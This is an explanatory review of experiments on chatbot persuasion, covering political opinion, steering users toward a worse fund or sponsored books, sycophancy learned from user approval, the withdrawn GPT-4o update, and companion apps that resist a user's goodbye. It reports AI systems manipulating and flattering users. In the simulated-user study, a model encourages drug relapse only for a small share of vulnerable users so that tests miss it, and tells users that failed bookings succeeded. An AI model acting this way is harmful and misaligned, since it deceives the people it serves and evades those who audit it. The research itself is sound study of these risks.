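*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, some participants watched a short video arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for lower in-state college tuition, and others discussed the subject with a chatbot. Testing adverts and chatbots in the same experiment makes the comparison fairer. The video raised the share who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots by an average of 20.3. On the minimum wage, chatbots shifted opinion by 13.6 points, compared with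 an estimated 5.9 for an advert. The advert estimate came from an earlier study because a technical fault had replaced the new experiment's video with a blank page.

But the chatbots had more time to persuade people. The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical conversation had seven turns and 614 words from the chatbot, which would take most people several minutes to read. A fairer test of skill would have given both the same time. To test practical value, researchers would also have to count the people who would watch a short advert but never start a conversation.

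The video's effect of 13.5 points can also be consistent with estimates that political adverts shift vote choice by less than 1 point, because Chen and colleagues asked about the same policy straight after the video, while a vote depends on many issues and on party loyalty. Small differences in how a study measures opinion can therefore affect its result more than whether a human or an AI made the argument.

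*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including 4 world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts. Hackenburg and colleagues had suggested that this might happen, because a model can produce relevant information almost instantly. That speed is particularly useful in a typed conversation, where debaters can't rely on voice or timing.

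Most of these measurements were taken immediately after the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after their first experiment and found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The original effect was about 10 points, so participants were still about 4 points closer to the chatbot's position. In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, about a third of a 2-to-3-point effect remained after a month, which is less than 1 point. Participants in both experiments had a single short conversation, and neither follow-up measured the effects of many conversations or of hearing the other side argue back.

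### How much personal data adds

A chatbot that knows a user's age, politics or personality could choose the arguments most likely to persuade that person. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, found that personal information gave GPT-4 a large advantage. They had 900 people debate a social or political question for about 10 minutes with either another person or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

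| Opponent | Odds of greater agreement, compared with a human without the data | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81% | +26% to +161% |
| GPT-4 without it | +22% | −16% to +77% |
| Human with personal data | −16% | −42% to +23% |

If 40% of people would agree with a human opponent after the debate, an 81% increase in odds would raise the figure to about 55%. Salvi and colleagues also report that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time. This excludes cases in which the two were equally persuasive, so it isn't the share of opponents GPT-4 persuaded.

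Access to personal data helped GPT-4 in this experiment, but the size of the benefit is uncertain, because the difference between GPT-4 with and without the data only just reached statistical significance (P = 0.04). The debates were also unusual because participants had to argue for a randomly assigned side. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, debating tended to push people further towards that side. Part of GPT-4's advantage with the data may therefore have been that it avoided provoking this reaction.

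Other results conflict on whether tailoring messages makes them more persuasive. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found in four studies with 1,788 people that ChatGPT's messages were more influential when it tailored them to the reader's psychological profile. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found little evidence that either tailored or interactive political messages were more persuasive than a single generic one.

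Hackenburg and colleagues had much larger samples and tried three ways of using personal information: putting the participant's starting opinion and reasons into the prompt, training models on personal data, and using the data to predict which reply would work best. Together, these methods added 0.43 points, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64, and none added more than 1 point in any experiment.

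The format may explain some of the disagreement. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage, so it had room for few arguments, and personal data about its opponent could help it select them. Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbots could make many arguments and see which ones the user answered. A user who writes that they oppose a new railway because of the cost has already told the chatbot what to talk about. The 0.43 points therefore measure only what personal data adds when the user's replies already guide the chatbot's arguments.

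These tests also used fairly basic facts about people. A company with years of somebody's private messages might find more useful information, so a small average effect in these experiments doesn't rule out a larger one for such a company.

### Facts, falsehoods and exploited biases

Good evidence should change people's minds, so a large effect on opinion doesn't prove that a chatbot exploited their biases. We also need to know how the chatbot persuaded them.

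Factual claims seem to have been more important than psychological technique. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, simply telling the chatbot to be persuasive worked better than telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values or to use deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens sympathetically and exchanges personal experiences. Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with an increase of 0.3 points in persuasion. Lin and colleagues examined 27 strategies and found that supplying facts was one of the best predictors of success, while emotional appeals were less effective. Science in Poland reports that when they prevented the chatbot from using facts in Canada, its effect fell by more than half.

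Trust in AI doesn't seem to explain the results either. Waldron describes a third study, in which a chatbot's arguments weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories even when they thought the chatbot was a human expert.

However, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of factual claims accounts for only 44% of the differences in persuasiveness between all the conditions they tested. Choosing the open-source models' replies by their predicted effect added only 1.15 claims per conversation but raised persuasion by 2.3 points. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would explain only about a third of a point. The method must also have favoured something else, perhaps clearer arguments or replies that played on the user's biases.

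In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the same prompt telling models to use facts made almost no difference on average. It lowered the persuasive effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points and slightly raised the effects of the other three models. A newer model may already use plenty of facts without being told to, in which case the instruction could make its arguments harder to follow.

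Inaccurate claims are a more serious problem for the view that chatbots persuade people rationally. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model to check 466,769 claims, after confirming that its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the changes that made chatbots more persuasive often made them less accurate. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time when it was told to use facts and 78% of the time otherwise. In the most persuasive combinations of changes, chatbots made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. That works out to between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with an average of about one.

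Chatbots pushed to make more claims may become less accurate because they run out of true ones. The evidence favours this explanation over the alternative, that falsehoods are more persuasive because a chatbot can invent exactly the fact it needs. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that false claims increased persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. They also told one model to make up information, and it became no more persuasive. But this instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test of how persuasive a chatbot could be if it lied more.

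False claims seem to be about as persuasive as true ones, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, which suggests that many people did not distinguish between them. Rational persuasion, as Akbulut and colleagues define it, succeeds only if the evidence stands up to the person's scrutiny. Someone who gets 22 claims in a nine-minute conversation has about 25 seconds for each, including the time it takes to read and reply, and can't check many of them. They may reasonably trust a source that is usually right, or they may have a bias towards treating the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. A chatbot could exploit that bias without knowing anything about the individual.

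A person can also reason well and still reach a false conclusion because the chatbot gave them false information. The harm then comes from misinformation rather than a weakness in their reasoning. True claims can also mislead if they all support one side, as David Rand, a senior author on both the *Nature* and *Science* papers, points out in Waldron's article. His point applies to every chatbot in these experiments that had instructions to argue for one position.

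A less accurate chatbot isn't always more persuasive. In all three countries, the chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more false claims, but in the United States the more accurate pro-Harris chatbot had the larger effect on opposing voters. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, training open-source models to imitate successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points without reducing persuasion. Choosing replies by their predicted effect on opinion lowered that share by 2.2 points, because the method didn't account for whether the replies were true.

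## Experiments in which an AI steers choices against the user's interest

To show that an AI can work against its user, researchers need a choice in which one option is worse for that person. A chatbot that changes someone's view of the minimum wage has not necessarily harmed them, because people disagree about which view is right. Researchers also need a comparison group to show what people would have chosen without the steering.

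### Steering without words

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan showed in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020) that software could steer people without arguing with them. They trained a neural network to imitate how people respond in a simple task. They then trained a second program, the *adversary*, until it could push the network towards a chosen pattern of behaviour, and tested the adversary on real people.

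In one task, participants repeatedly chose between two options in the hope of a reward. The adversary set the rewards before each choice and had to assign them to both options equally often, yet participants picked the option it favored about 70% of the time. It achieved this partly by assigning the other option's rewards to turns when the participant was unlikely to choose that option, so the rewards went uncollected. In a second task, participants had to press a key for one shape and hold back for another, and the adversary ordered the shapes to cause more mistakes. The third task was an investment game in which the adversary played the participant's partner.

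The adversary depended on many quick choices with immediate feedback. A video feed provides these, but someone choosing a pension fund may decide only once, so an AI can influence that decision only through words.

### A fund that is always worse

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) gave participants a choice between two funds that tracked the same invented share index and differed only in their fees. The fund with lower fees paid more however the index moved, so choosing the other was provably wrong. Economists say that the better fund *dominates* the other.

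Participants received 100 units of income in each of six periods. They first decided how much to invest per period, and only then saw the fees. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while fund B charged 6 units and 3%. For someone who invests x units each period,

final value = (x − purchase fee) × (1 − percentage fee) × growth of the index

Growth is the same for both funds, so it doesn't affect which one is better. If someone invests 50 units, fund A gives 48 × 0.91 = 43.7 before growth and fund B gives 44 × 0.97 = 42.7. If they invest 100, fund A gives 89.2 and fund B gives 91.2. The two funds are equal at 66.7 units, so A is better for people who invest less than that and B is better for people who invest more.

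The researchers told a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini how much the participant had invested and which fund, chosen at random, to promote. They gave it no arguments or tactics. Other participants got advice from a human or no advice. The table shows how many chose the better fund.

| Adviser | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
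| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better fund. The ordinary chatbot raised that share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Participants most often sent the chatbot just one message.

Among people who invested at least 67 units, 88% chose correctly without advice, but only 48% did so when the chatbot promoted the worse fund. These participants scored higher on financial literacy than those who invested less, and Greubel and colleagues take this as a sign that financial knowledge may not protect people. But many of them may have been right by luck. Without advice, most people in both groups picked the fund with the lower percentage fee, which happened to be the better fund for those who invested more. Among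 people who invested less, only 28% chose correctly without advice, much worse than chance. The chatbot may therefore have led many of the larger investors to abandon a rule of thumb rather than a sound calculation.

People for whom the shortcut failed had the most to gain from good advice. The ordinary chatbot raised their rate of correct choices from 28% to 74% when it promoted the better fund.

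### Chatbots compared with human advisers

The human advisers earned £2.50 if the participant chose the fund they promoted, and participants knew that the adviser's bonus depended on their choice. The fairest comparison is therefore with the bank's chatbot, which also had a disclosed financial interest. It beat the untrained advisers by 9.9 points when promoting the better fund and by 13.6 points when promoting the worse one.

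The AI's lead over professionals is much less certain. Only 200 participants talked to a professional, and when both the AI and the professionals promoted the worse fund, the gap of about 4 points could easily be due to chance. Professionals may have done better than untrained advisers because they understood the product. Over a third of people without advice got the answer wrong, and an untrained adviser who can't tell which fund is better may struggle to argue for either. GPT-5 mini identified the better fund in 99% of 1,000 test cases when the researchers asked it to.

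Chatbots and humans gave clear recommendations about equally often, and both talked mainly about fees. Differences in their arguments and style did not explain the chatbots' advantage. The researchers then had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was, without telling it which adviser was human. Adjusting for these ratings shrank the chatbots' lead from 12.2 points to 2.2. But this explains little about the advantage, since the ratings don't show what made the advice persuasive.

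### Steering shoppers

Often no single product is right for a shopper, so a sales assistant can find a reason to recommend almost anything. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 528 people in the United Kingdom had ten minutes with a GPT-4 shopping assistant before choosing between two novels by Haruki Murakami. The researchers secretly told the assistant which book to favour and instructed it not to lie. One user said they liked fantasy and crime novels most. The assistant replied that *Kafka on the Shore* was closer to fantasy, but recommended *Norwegian Wood* as a change for such an adventurous reader. About 36% of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had been told to favour the other book.

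Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, used a catalogue of 5,495 real e-books and randomly made a fifth of them "sponsored". Among people who used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top, 22.4% chose one, hardly more than the 20% expected by chance. The share was only slightly higher, at 26.8%, among people who used a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2% did. The five language models they tested had similar effects.

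The persuasive chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book, but they also described the alternatives briefly and attached warnings to them. Users were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbot disparaged the alternatives more. The chatbots chose their own tactics, so this is only a correlation, but it suggests that checking only an assistant's claims about the product it recommends could miss much of the steering.

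Language models can also steer choices by accident. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) found that language models changed the tone of the reviews and news interviews they summarised in about 22% of cases. In a follow-up test with 70 people, 84% of those who read AI summaries of product reviews said they would buy the product, compared with 52% of those who read the originals. The difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of 62%, though UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes it as "32% more likely".

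The researchers picked summaries with extreme changes for this test, such as from negative to positive. In their sample of Amazon reviews, only about 1% to 2% of summaries made that change. If such summaries raised purchases by 32 points, the average effect across all summaries would be about 0.6 points at most. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would probably discourage buyers. Most of the models were small or old, so newer ones may distort reviews less.

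### Noticing the influence

Werner and colleagues found that 61% of participants noticed the steering when asked about it afterwards, although the paper's title suggests otherwise. The researchers had told everyone in advance that the assistant served a seller who wanted to sell some books more than others, which probably helped them notice. Even those who noticed were more likely to choose the favoured book.

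Participants in the e-book experiment received no such hint, and only 22% of those who talked to the persuasive chatbot reported any bias. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, that share fell to 15%, but the share choosing sponsored books also fell, from 61.2% to 40.7%. A company that wants to avoid detection may therefore have to accept less influence.

Disclosure offered little protection in either shopping or investing. Salvi and colleagues warned one group that the chatbot would promote some books and labeled each of those books "Sponsored." In this group, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, a drop of 5.7 percentage points that could be due to chance. The investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that the bank might profit from their choice, but they followed that chatbot's advice as often as other investors followed the ordinary chatbot's.

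But the bank's disclosure didn't say which fund earned the bonus, so investors couldn't tell whether the bank's interests conflicted with their own. Given the margin of error, the disclosure could also have reduced bad choices by up to about 9 points. In political conversations, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade did reduce the chatbot's effect.

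### More manipulation, but not always more influence

Akbulut and colleagues tested whether a chatbot has more influence when it uses more manipulative tactics. They ran nine studies with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, covering public policy, finance and health. They gave one version of the chatbot a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to favour a riskier fund, and told it not to deceive. They told another version to pursue its goal with manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. A control group turned over cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to a chatbot.

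The table shows how many of the participants who initially leaned against the promoted side switched to it, and how many of all participants committed money at the end. They could donate to a campaign, stake a bonus on their chosen investments, or give up part of a bonus for a trial of a food supplement.

| Outcome | Cards | Chatbot with a goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
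| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The chatbots changed people's minds much more often than they changed what people did with their money. Of the three money outcomes, only the one for finance differed significantly between the groups. Even that difference doesn't show that people backed the fund the chatbot had promoted, because they could stake the bonus on the mix of funds they had chosen themselves.

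In health, the chatbot given only a goal did worse than the cards on one measure. Among people who already leaned towards the promoted supplement or had no preference, 50% of those who talked to the chatbot became much more favourable, compared with 58% of those who read the cards. The health cards presented the arguments as reviews by other users, which may have been more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. Participants also found the health chatbot less helpful and more repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training on medical topics may have made it follow its instructions more rigidly.

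The researchers counted manipulative tactics only in the policy conversations. There, the chatbot used at least one tactic in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8% when given only a goal, but the two groups barely differed in how many people switched sides or donated. In the health conversations, the instruction to manipulate raised the share of people who switched supplements from 41% to 55%, so the policy result doesn't show that manipulative tactics are ineffective in general.

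The chatbot attacked another group of people more often in conversations that changed the participant's belief, and appealed to fear or guilt more often in conversations that didn't. These correlations can't show which tactics work, because the chatbot may use fear when somebody is already resisting. Another language model counted the tactics, and in borderline cases it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time. The comparison between the two versions of the chatbot is more trustworthy, because the researchers randomly assigned participants to them.

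A smaller trial also found that giving the AI psychological tactics made little difference. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people discuss imaginary purchases or emotional problems with one of three versions of GPT-4o. The first tried to help the user. The second earned points for steering the user towards a harmful option, such as a product that might not exist or one with hidden subscription costs. The third had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics. In the purchase scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases when the steering AI had no list of tactics and 59.6% when it had one.

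Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to influence people. But the second version also received the user's personality scores and instructions to consider the associated weaknesses. The trial therefore shows that a list of tactics added little to a prompt that already encouraged manipulation. A chatbot with a commercial goal and no such instructions might behave differently.

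### What the chatbot is compared with

The size of a steering effect depends heavily on what the comparison group received. The table shows how many people made the choice the chatbot encouraged.

| Choice | Comparison group received | Comparison group | Steered group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse fund | No advice | 36% | 66% |
| Worse fund | A chatbot promoting the better fund | 13% | 66% |
| Sponsored book | A search page | 22% | 61% |
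| Sponsored book | A chatbot with neutral descriptions | 27% | 61% |
| Harmful product | A chatbot trying to help | 28% | 61% |

The biased chatbot shifted fund choices by 29 points compared with no advice, and by 53 points compared with a chatbot promoting the better fund. The larger figure better indicates what customers would lose if a company made an honest assistant biased, because GPT-5 mini nearly always found the better fund when asked. In a 2026 survey cited by Greubel and colleagues, 54% of 836 British retail investors had already used AI for investment information.

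People chose sponsored books about as often with the search page as with the neutral chatbot. This suggests that the instruction to persuade caused nearly all of the effect, and the conversational format very little.

Werner and colleagues had no neutral group, so their 36% is the difference between steering people towards one novel and steering them towards the other. A neutral assistant's result would probably fall between the two. If it fell halfway, each instruction would have moved choices by 18 points. The comparable figure in the fund experiment is the 53-point gap between the two directions of steering.

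A weak control can also make a chatbot look more powerful. In Akbulut and colleagues' finance studies, the odds of strengthening an existing preference were 4.8 times as high with the manipulative chatbot as with the control cards. In health, the odds were almost equal, even though the chatbot strengthened preferences more often there (59%) than in finance (49%). The results differed because the cards strengthened preferences for 58% of people in health but only 17% in finance.

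The same problem affects Sabour and colleagues' claim that people are easier to manipulate over money than over emotional problems. Users of the manipulative chatbot made harmful switches in 61% of purchase cases and 42% of emotional ones, but users of the helpful chatbot also made them in 28% and 13% of cases. The manipulative chatbot therefore added about 33 points for purchases and about 30 for emotional problems, which is hardly any difference. The paper's abstract gives the helpful chatbot's purchase figure as 36% instead of 28%, which would make the effect smaller for purchases, at about 26 points, than for emotional problems.

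### Invented products and small stakes

Most of these experiments removed the things that help people resist a sales pitch. The funds and supplements were fictional, so nobody could have used them before or heard about them from a friend. Sabour and colleagues left out brand names so that existing loyalties wouldn't affect choices, and Werner and colleagues picked two similar books by one author for much the same reason. Akbulut and colleagues barred participants from leaving the browser window, which made it harder to look things up. The results therefore apply best to unfamiliar products that people buy without checking elsewhere.

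Participants also had little to lose. In the fund experiment, 400 units were worth £1. If the index performed as expected, someone who invested everything and chose the worse fund would lose about 22 units, or less than 6 pence. The largest expected loss was about 9 pence, for someone who invested the minimum. Few people would spend long comparing fees to avoid such a small loss, and following the chatbot's advice was a reasonable way to save time.

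The e-book experiment used real products, but its participants didn't seem to care much which one they got. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet more than 60% of people preferred a $1 bonus to the book they had just chosen. Salvi and colleagues note that people who talked to the persuasive chatbot were no more likely to take the dollar, and infer that the chatbot had created genuine interest. At the least, there is no sign that these people valued their books less. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so a sponsored book was as likely to suit a participant as any other. When participants learned about the steering, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points.

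Larger sums might make people more careful, but in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiments with dark patterns, a higher price did not make people better at refusing. Greubel and colleagues also cite research on Indian insurance agents who worked on commission and recommended products that were strictly worse for the customer. Testing a chatbot this way with people's own savings would be hard to justify, since Akbulut and colleagues rule out causing real harm in an experiment. Evidence about large losses will more likely come from the records of companies that already use such systems.

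## Chatbots trained on user approval

The chatbots in the fund and shopping experiments promoted something because researchers had told them to. A chatbot can also learn to tell people what they want to hear without being instructed to, because companies train it partly on people's approval. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, which means flattering users or agreeing with them instead of giving accurate answers or good advice.

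### How approval becomes a training signal

After a language model has learned from a large body of text, its developer gives it prompts, scores its replies and adjusts it so that replies like the high-scoring ones become more likely. People can't score every reply, so developers often collect a sample of human judgements and train a second model, a *preference model*, to predict them. Its predictions serve as the scores. The judgements may come from paid raters or from users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note that developers now also train models on text generated from written principles, but that human feedback remains central.

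A thumbs-up shows somebody liked a reply when they rated it. Training a chatbot on that rating assumes the reply was also good for them, much as the host in Kleinberg and colleagues' example assumed that an empty bowl meant the guest wanted more chips. Rating a reply is more deliberate than watching another video, so it is closer to a stated preference. But people often rate a reply before acting on its advice or finding out whether it was true.

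Suppose a user plans to leave a steady job to sell candles and asks a chatbot what it thinks. One possible reply points out that the user's savings would cover only four months' rent, and another calls the plan inspired. The developer scores each reply from 0 to 1 for quality and for predicted approval, and gives approval a weight of a:

score = (1 − a) × quality + a × approval

The frank reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and the flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has a weight, a, of 0.3 and quality has the remaining 0.7, the frank reply scores higher overall, 0.71 to 0.62. If a is 0.5, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65, even though the developer never asked for flattery and both quality and approval may be reasonable to measure.

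### Simulated users who reward harmful replies

For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on the approval of simulated users. Two of them, Micah Carroll and Anca Dragan, had earlier simulated recommenders that changed their users' tastes.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model towards conversations that these simulated users rated highly and away from those they rated poorly, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

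In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved if it encouraged them. In another, users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed with an error they couldn't see. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. Google's Gemma 2 models, including the largest, also learned harmful behaviour.

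Many real people would disapprove of a therapist who encouraged a relapse, so the researchers repeated the therapy simulation with only a small share of users who would approve. Even when these were 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions, and it encouraged their relapses while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This strategy earns the most approval, because encouraging everyone would displease the other 98%. It is also hard to detect, because a random check of 50 conversations would include only one of these users on average.

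The researchers tried mixing standard safety examples into the training, but this did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when these examples made up three-quarters of the data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped more. In the booking simulation, however, this filtering led the model to stop lying about bookings and start talking customers out of making them, which was harder to detect.

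Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often failed to detect the change, and never detected it when only 2% of users were vulnerable. The safety examples improved the test scores but left most of the harmful advice.

These results depend on how the simulated users behaved. Williams and colleagues chose situations in which they expected problems, and they set the 2% figure themselves rather than estimating how many real people would reward harmful advice. They also described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, although the model still learned to target them when the descriptions didn't say they were gullible. Testing this on real people would be expensive and possibly unethical. The researchers cite a 2024 study by Wen and others, which found that training on human feedback taught models to mislead real raters about factual and programming questions.

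They also argue that users are easier to exploit than paid raters. A model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its reply, but a user's messages can reveal what that user would like to hear.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company completed the release on Friday 25 April and recognised the problem by Sunday. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement about the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

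The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the candle example, this would be like raising a from 0.3 to 0.5. But the company called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements, so we can't tell how much of the increase in sycophancy came from the clicks.

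Before the release, OpenAI tested the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. In these tests, OpenAI measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies, and patterns of use. Users' ratings had also helped train the model, so a model that had learned to please people too much was likely to pass.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company's published guidelines discouraged sycophancy, but it had no release test for it. OpenAI released the model anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted.

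OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would block releases over behavioural problems even when user trials looked good. It also promised to take testers' impressions more seriously. In its first statement, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", a passage Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

OpenAI also found that memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it generally did. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports a test using two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Giving models a profile of the user tended to make them more agreeable, with an increase of 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

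### How flattery affects people in a conflict

The withdrawal doesn't show how sycophancy affected ChatGPT's users. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed what people had done or planned to do, then tested the effects of sycophancy in experiments.

On general questions about personal matters, human advisers endorsed the person's actions 39% of the time, while the models seem to have done so about 87% of the time. The paper gives the models' rate as 48% higher, but its chart shows this as a difference from the human figure, so it seems to mean 48 percentage points. The models' rate counts only replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected the action, which were fewer than a third of a typical model's replies. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether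 they have behaved badly. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

In two of the experiments, a total of 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute from that forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to either approve or disapprove. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored, on scales from 1 to 7, with approving replies than with disapproving ones.

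| | First imagined dispute study | Second imagined dispute study | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received approval, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproval. Participants still rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted their source more, and said they were more likely to return to it. In the second study, participants trusted the reply more if they believed that a person, rather than an AI, had written it, but it had no greater effect on their judgement of the conflict.

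The main weakness is the lack of a neutral chatbot for comparison. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found people often read them as approval. The results therefore measure the gap between approval and disapproval, and people may have preferred the approving chatbot partly because they disliked being criticized. They might also have liked a tactful reply that explained the other person's side.

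In the discussions of real conflicts, nobody had established who was at fault. If a participant had behaved reasonably, the disapproving chatbot gave the bad advice. The experiment shows that chatbots can influence how people see their own conflicts, but the imagined disputes provide better evidence that flattery makes people's judgement worse. All three experiments measured intentions straight after the reply, so they don't show whether anyone's relationship suffered.

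People can recognise flattery when researchers ask about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants' sycophancy ratings were 2.32 standard deviations higher for highly sycophantic chatbots than for less sycophantic ones. But Cheng and colleagues' participants often described the approving chatbot as objective or fair.

Sycophantic chatbots may mislead even users who know about sycophancy. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a theoretical model of a perfectly rational user who suspects that a chatbot is sycophantic but doesn't know how sycophantic it is. This user can still become convinced of something false. Moderate flattery can be more misleading than heavy flattery, because the user quickly notices heavy flattery and becomes sceptical.

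### Companion apps that try to delay a goodbye

Companion apps offer conversations with an artificial friend or partner. Most earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so they can profit from longer use as well as from users' approval. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what these apps do when a user tries to leave.

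The researchers had GPT-4o pose as a user on six popular apps, chat briefly and then say goodbye. They recorded 200 responses to these goodbyes on each app. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of responses used guilt, curiosity or another emotional tactic to keep the user talking, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. None of the responses from the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, used these tactics.

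The audit doesn't show how often real users encounter such responses, because many leave without saying goodbye. In three collections of real conversations with other chatbots and Flourish, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell. The audit can't show whether the companies designed the responses, since a model could learn to act like a clingy friend from its training data.

To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, and participants could leave or continue. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies (the neutral one was slightly different) and rated how much it would make them want to stop using the app.

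| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Desire to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in words | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

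When the chatbot promised that it had one more thing to say, people stayed because they were curious. Some of the other replies made people angry, and they wrote back to object. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. In about 75% of 250 conversations that continued after one of the five manipulative replies, people repeated that they were leaving. Many did so politely, even when the chatbot had pretended to grab them.

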